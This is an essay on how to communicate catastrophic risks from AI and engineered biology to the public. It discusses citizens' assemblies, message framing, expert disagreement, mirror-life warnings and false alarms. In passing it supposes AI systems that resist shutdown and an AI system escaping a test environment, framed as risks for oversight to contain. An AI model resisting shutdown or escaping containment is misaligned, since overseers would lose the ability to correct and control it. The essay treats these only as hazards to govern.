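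There is good evidence that the format of a number affects how well people reason with it. In 1995 Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage gave people problems such as working out how likely a woman with a positive mammogram was to have breast cancer. People got 16% of the problems right when the information came as percentages and 46% when it came as counts of people. Davies and Roy-Stang cite experiments in which graphs of probabilities, or the chance to draw samples from a distribution, improved people's judgements, and suggest similar tools for teaching about possible futures of AI.

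But doctors can count how many women have breast cancer, whereas nobody can estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe by counting past cases. A chart of 1,000 human figures with 30 in red would show the AI experts' 3% estimate clearly, but it would also make the estimate look like a count. People using a tool to draw samples from a made-up distribution would mainly learn its designer's opinion. It would be more honest to give several groups' estimates side by side and say that they are judgements.

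Telling people that experts agree has a small effect on what they believe. In 2022, Aart van Stekelenburg and colleagues pooled 43 experiments on contested subjects such as climate change. Telling people about a scientific consensus raised their estimate of how far scientists agree by 0.55 standard deviations, but it moved their own beliefs by only 0.12. For AI, experts don't agree on the odds of catastrophe, so there is no consensus on them to report. In Trippenbach and colleagues' message test, describing a risk also worked better than appealing to consensus, at least for messages about jobs and children.

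Changing the messenger should help if people distrust the current one. *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (EPFL AI Center, 2026) includes a survey of 734 residents of French-speaking Switzerland, in which 57% highly trusted universities to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies. The people who know the most advanced systems best work for technology companies, which few respondents highly trusted.

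Trust in scientists also varies between groups. Mackey, Villanueva and colleagues (2026) surveyed 7,066 US adults for *U.S. public attitudes on public engagement with scientists* and found that 68% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans thought scientists act in the public's best interests. A professor who reassures one audience may therefore put off another. And if people distrust an institution because of its record, as Wynne's sheep farmers did, a popular spokesperson doesn't improve that record.

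### What happened when people deliberated

In a citizens' assembly, a randomly selected group spends several days hearing from experts and agreeing on proposals. A deliberative poll surveys a representative sample before and after it reads and discusses balanced material, and ideally also surveys a control group that doesn't deliberate. Both methods give people a reason to learn about a subject that a busy person could sensibly ignore.

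The Swiss assembly met for four days in November 2025. Its 40 members viewed AI more favourably on average afterwards, according to their own answers at the end. They wrote 20 proposals on five issues: the role of the state, access and education, work, telling human creations from AI ones, and responsible use. Catastrophe wasn't one of the five issues, although 63% had been very or extremely concerned in the survey beforehand that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable. In their opening message, the members did call for limits on AI systems' power to make decisions by themselves.

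It is hard to say what caused the more favourable view. There was no control group, and the opening lecture covered the history of AI, how it works, what it needs and Swiss projects. The EPFL AI Center organised the assembly, helped to pay for it and supplied the lecturer. One proposal is to provide lasting funds for AI research at institutions such as EPFL. However, the members rated the organisers as very neutral.

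Other forums have had broadly similar results. In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that they favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were open to medical or financial uses with safeguards, such as a person's approval before the final step. Meta, Microsoft and four other companies were partners in the project. An earlier forum had about 900 participants in five countries and a control group of about 1,000. According to Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, participants in several of the countries saw much more benefit in AI afterwards but still struggled with technical points such as why chatbots make things up.

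This evidence shows how people feel about everyday AI once they know more about it, but not what they would think about catastrophic risk after studying it, because the organisers were asking other questions. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* (October 2025) was about algorithms that help decide who gets a job, a home or medical care. Ireland's youth juries, described in NYCI's *Irish Young People Decode AI* (2026), discussed the environment, chatbots, misinformation, education, jobs and regulation. In biotechnology, CARMA's *Cultivating Debate* (2026) reports on a year-long British forum about meat grown from animal cells.

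When extinction was the subject, opinion moved the other way. Kestin and Soares report that the Harvard audience's median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%, and that 96% of those who answered afterwards agreed that the risk should be a global priority. That audience had chosen to attend, and the main speaker was an advocate. Still, the contrast suggests that the agenda and the speakers strongly influence informed opinion. An assembly on catastrophic risk would need both a convinced speaker and a sceptical one, and a sample of people who hadn't come because they were worried.

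Even a well-run assembly informs very few people. The Swiss organisers wrote to 7,000 addresses, 734 people answered the survey, and 177 of those offered to give up four days. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* suggests reaching everyone else through media coverage and advocates who repeat the participants' reasons. There is also little sign that the public is demanding assemblies. A British petition for one on AI closed in September 2025 with 85 signatures (Parallel Parliament's *Hold an urgent Citizens’ Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations*). In Ireland the push came from politicians, when a parliamentary committee recommended an assembly in June (Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

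In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposes a much larger exercise. AI companies would use their chatbots to consult hundreds of millions of people within months, and slower human assemblies would follow. She acknowledges that AI models can flatten the diversity of human opinion and that the companies would control the models. The Swiss trust figures suggest that many people would doubt the result.

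A cheaper method is to brief people within a survey. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) explains to respondents how AI works before asking them about policy. The University of Maryland reports that 78% of those surveyed favoured letting the government audit AI programs already in use and require companies to fix any problems, including 82% of Republicans and 78% of Democrats. The overall figure was 77% in 2024.

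### Should campaigners talk about jobs instead?

Trippenbach and colleagues would build public support by emphasizing jobs and children, the themes that did best in their message test. They expect the resulting policies to help against catastrophe too. For example, anger over suicides linked to chatbots could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. Regulators could later use the same powers against more dangerous systems. Their model is environmental policy, where separate worries about air, wildlife and energy grew into one lasting political cause.

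They also have a good moral defence. Present harms are worth preventing for their own sake, and people in a coalition often support the same law for different reasons. A parent who wants chatbots tested to protect her son has not been tricked just because other supporters are worried about extinction.

One objection is that these policies may not reduce catastrophic risks. Age limits on chatbots and retraining schemes do nothing about engineered viruses or AI systems that resist shutdown. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that a campaign could stall at such measures, or that opponents could dismiss it as a moral panic. The Swiss assembly provides some evidence both for and against the objection. Its ten proposals for policymakers include a federal AI office and an independent audit body, which could be useful against catastrophic risks, but also a tax on providers whose AI destroys jobs,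 stronger copyright and money for sports clubs.

The other objection is that messages chosen for their effect can mislead. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend using the availability heuristic. They say a widely reported suicide makes people think such deaths are more common than they may be, and they value such stories for raising the importance of AI, however common the deaths are. A campaign that follows this advice benefits from an error it could correct by telling the same story and also saying how common such deaths are, if anyone knows.

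Speakers can also mislead people about their own motives. For example, a campaigner whose real worry is extinction might talk only about jobs. Everything she says may be true, but her listeners might judge her advice differently if they knew what she wanted the law to do. A reasonable test is whether she could tell them why she chose that subject without losing their support.

She may not need to choose between extinction and present harms, since warnings of extinction did not consistently reduce concern about present harms in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. The case for not mentioning extinction also depends partly on psychology that nobody has tested on messages about AI, as Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge. Landemore also argues against relying on fear, calling "doomism" a terrible organising principle. She thinks people respond to a positive story they helped to write, though this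 is her opinion rather than an experimental result.

### What it costs to call people biased or ignorant

In 1941 the writer C. S. Lewis complained about people who assume that an opponent is wrong and go straight to explaining how he came to be so silly. Someone who attributes a sceptic's doubts to fear of death risks doing the same. If the sceptic's objection was that nobody has shown how an AI system would get out of a data centre, this explanation insults her without answering it.

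A person accused of bias can just as easily accuse her accuser of it. Davies and Roy-Stang apply their list of biases to AI developers and safety researchers as well as the public. People are bad at recognizing their own biases. Emily Pronin and colleagues found in 2002 that people considered themselves less prone to a range of biases than the average American.

Communicators can still address bias, using remedies that help whoever is wrong without accusing anyone. Davies and Roy-Stang suggest thinking of more options before choosing one, and giving each committee member the list of options in a different random order.

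Assuming ignorance causes similar problems. A speaker who treats every objection as a misunderstanding will repeat the argument to people who understood it and disagreed, as some of the AI experts in Field's survey did. Sceptics can also reply that the people who warn about AI know too little about how it works.

In the survey of Americans by Mackey and colleagues, 77% thought scientists want to correct misguided beliefs, and 41% thought scientists value hearing public views that might change their minds about the ethics of their research. People don't seem to object to being taught, as 89% wanted science events to give them a chance to learn how science works, but 78% wanted to be able to express their ethical and social concerns there. They were evenly split on whether public opinion should help guide science policy, with 51% saying the issues are too complex for the average person.

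It is safer to start by assuming that people lack knowledge than that they are biased, because a lack of knowledge is easy to check. A communicator can ask someone to explain the argument in their own words. If they can't, an explanation may help. Someone who can explain it has probably rejected it for a reason, and the next step is to ask for that reason. Bias is much harder to test for in a single conversation, and people usually stop talking if they are treated as biased.

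### Describing a biological danger safely

A full explanation of the risk from engineered pathogens could help an attacker, but most of what citizens need to know is different from what an attacker needs.

| A citizen's question | What a communicator can say | What to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| What could happen? | An altered virus could spread more easily between people | Which changes would do this |
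| Is it possible? | Whether scientists have done it, or when they think they could | The methods, and how to get past the difficult steps |
| What would reduce the risk? | Laboratory rules, screening of DNA orders, monitoring, vaccines | Weaknesses in those defences that someone could exploit |

Details that are harmless separately can be dangerous together, so a biosecurity specialist should read the text before publication. Communicators can't remove the risk entirely, because even a vague warning might give someone an idea.

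The danger in the 2024 warning about mirror life, for example, can be explained in a few sentences without explaining how to make anything. Many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and life uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms, though nobody has made one. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, and it could then infect people, animals and plants with little to stop it. *Mirror life* (2025), a set of slides from the scientists behind the warning, summarises the issue nearly as briefly: mirror bacteria could be possible in 10 to 30 years, would have limited practical benefit, could pose an unprecedented risk and should not be created.

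The timing made openness less risky, because a warning about something that nobody can build for a decade gives an attacker little immediate help and everyone else time to prepare. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* also argues that secrecy would not work, because the materials and skills exist around the world, and that openness builds trust. Publishing a warning about a danger that someone could create next month would call for more caution.

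### When experts can act without the public

The public had not demanded action on mirror life before scientists warned about it. The warning, *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues), came from 38 scientists, including some who had worked towards creating mirror life. They also published a 299-page technical report. They called for a ban on research that could lead to a mirror organism (Zimmer, 2024). According to AAI (2025), an association of immunologists, they asked funders not to support the work and scientists to pause it.

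This seems to have had an effect. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several US funders have said they won't pay for research aimed at creating mirror life, and that the authors don't believe anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria. *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) points out that awareness remains limited outside specialist circles and that governments have not set out a policy. So a few dozen people may have reduced a catastrophic risk that almost no one else had heard of.

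The scientists who gave up trying to create mirror life were in an unusual position. Few laboratories could do the work, a small number of funders could stop it, and the scientists lost little because they could still study individual mirror molecules. None of this is true of advanced AI. Companies have spent enormous sums on it and compete with one another, and specialists disagree about the danger. Restraining its development would probably require laws, and politicians have little reason to pass them against the wishes of a rich industry unless voters care.

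Voluntary restraint may not be enough for mirror life either, since it doesn't bind anyone who disagrees. One contributor to Issues in Science and Technology's *A Firebreak for Mirror Life* would block a wide area of research around it, even if that meant losing some useful science. The loss could include future medicines, so patients have a stake in the decision. Specialists are also unsure. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with "Mirror Life"* (Gillum, Daemmrich and Vogel, 2025) describes an October 2025 workshop where organisers polled about 125 biosafety officers, scientists, policy staff and others. A fund set up to promote discussion of these risks helped to pay for the workshop. In the poll, 36% didn't know how risky it would be to create mirror life, and respondents were split on whether to prohibit research aimed at creating it. But 80% thought governments should already be considering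 rules. A communicator could honestly report that 80% as agreement if she also reported the uncertainty.

Gillum and colleagues recall criticism of the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering with little public involvement. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, by contrast, the mayor told Harvard and MIT scientists to explain themselves in plain English, and a community board helped shape local rules. The biotechnology company Biogen built its pilot plant there because the rules were clear and consistent. This is only one city, but it counts against the fear that involving laypeople stops research.

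*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* sensibly divides the work between citizens and specialists. Citizens are well placed to say how much risk is acceptable and to review afterwards whether officials acted properly. Specialists should diagnose technical failures and respond to emergencies, within limits that citizens helped set in advance. If an AI system escapes from a test environment, engineers should contain it without waiting for an assembly, but the public could decide beforehand who may order a shutdown. The division is harder to apply when experts disagree about the facts, because people then have to decide how much risk to accept without knowing how much there is.

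### What could go wrong if more people engaged

People who accept that a catastrophe is likely may conclude that nothing can prevent it. In 2021, Caroline Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, and 56% agreed that humanity is doomed because of climate change. They hadn't necessarily given up, since frightened people sometimes campaign harder. But frightening messages work better when people also hear that they can do something, so a warning that suggests no action is likely to cause little except distress.

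Wider attention could also divide people by party. Kahan has compared how the United States introduced vaccines against two sexually transmitted viruses, hepatitis B and HPV. The hepatitis B vaccine became routine through ordinary medical channels without much political conflict, while the HPV vaccine arrived with a national campaign to make it compulsory for schoolgirls and became a partisan issue. If Kahan is right that the campaign caused the split, a high-profile campaign can destroy existing agreement. Republicans and Democrats support government audits of AI about equally, and campaigners could lose that shared support by making audits a party cause.

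Finally, the alarm could be false. In 1976 the US government feared a swine flu pandemic and vaccinated more than 40 million people. The pandemic never came, and the vaccine caused roughly one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, for every 100,000 people who received it. A false alarm about AI could delay useful medicines, and one about laboratories could stop vaccine research.

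False alarms may make people ignore later warnings. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of warnings had been false. Yet many correct warnings will look false afterwards. If specialists warn of ten unrelated dangers, each with a true 10% chance of happening, there is a 35% chance that none happens. Communicators can limit the damage by including in each warning the odds and the evidence that would lead them to withdraw it.
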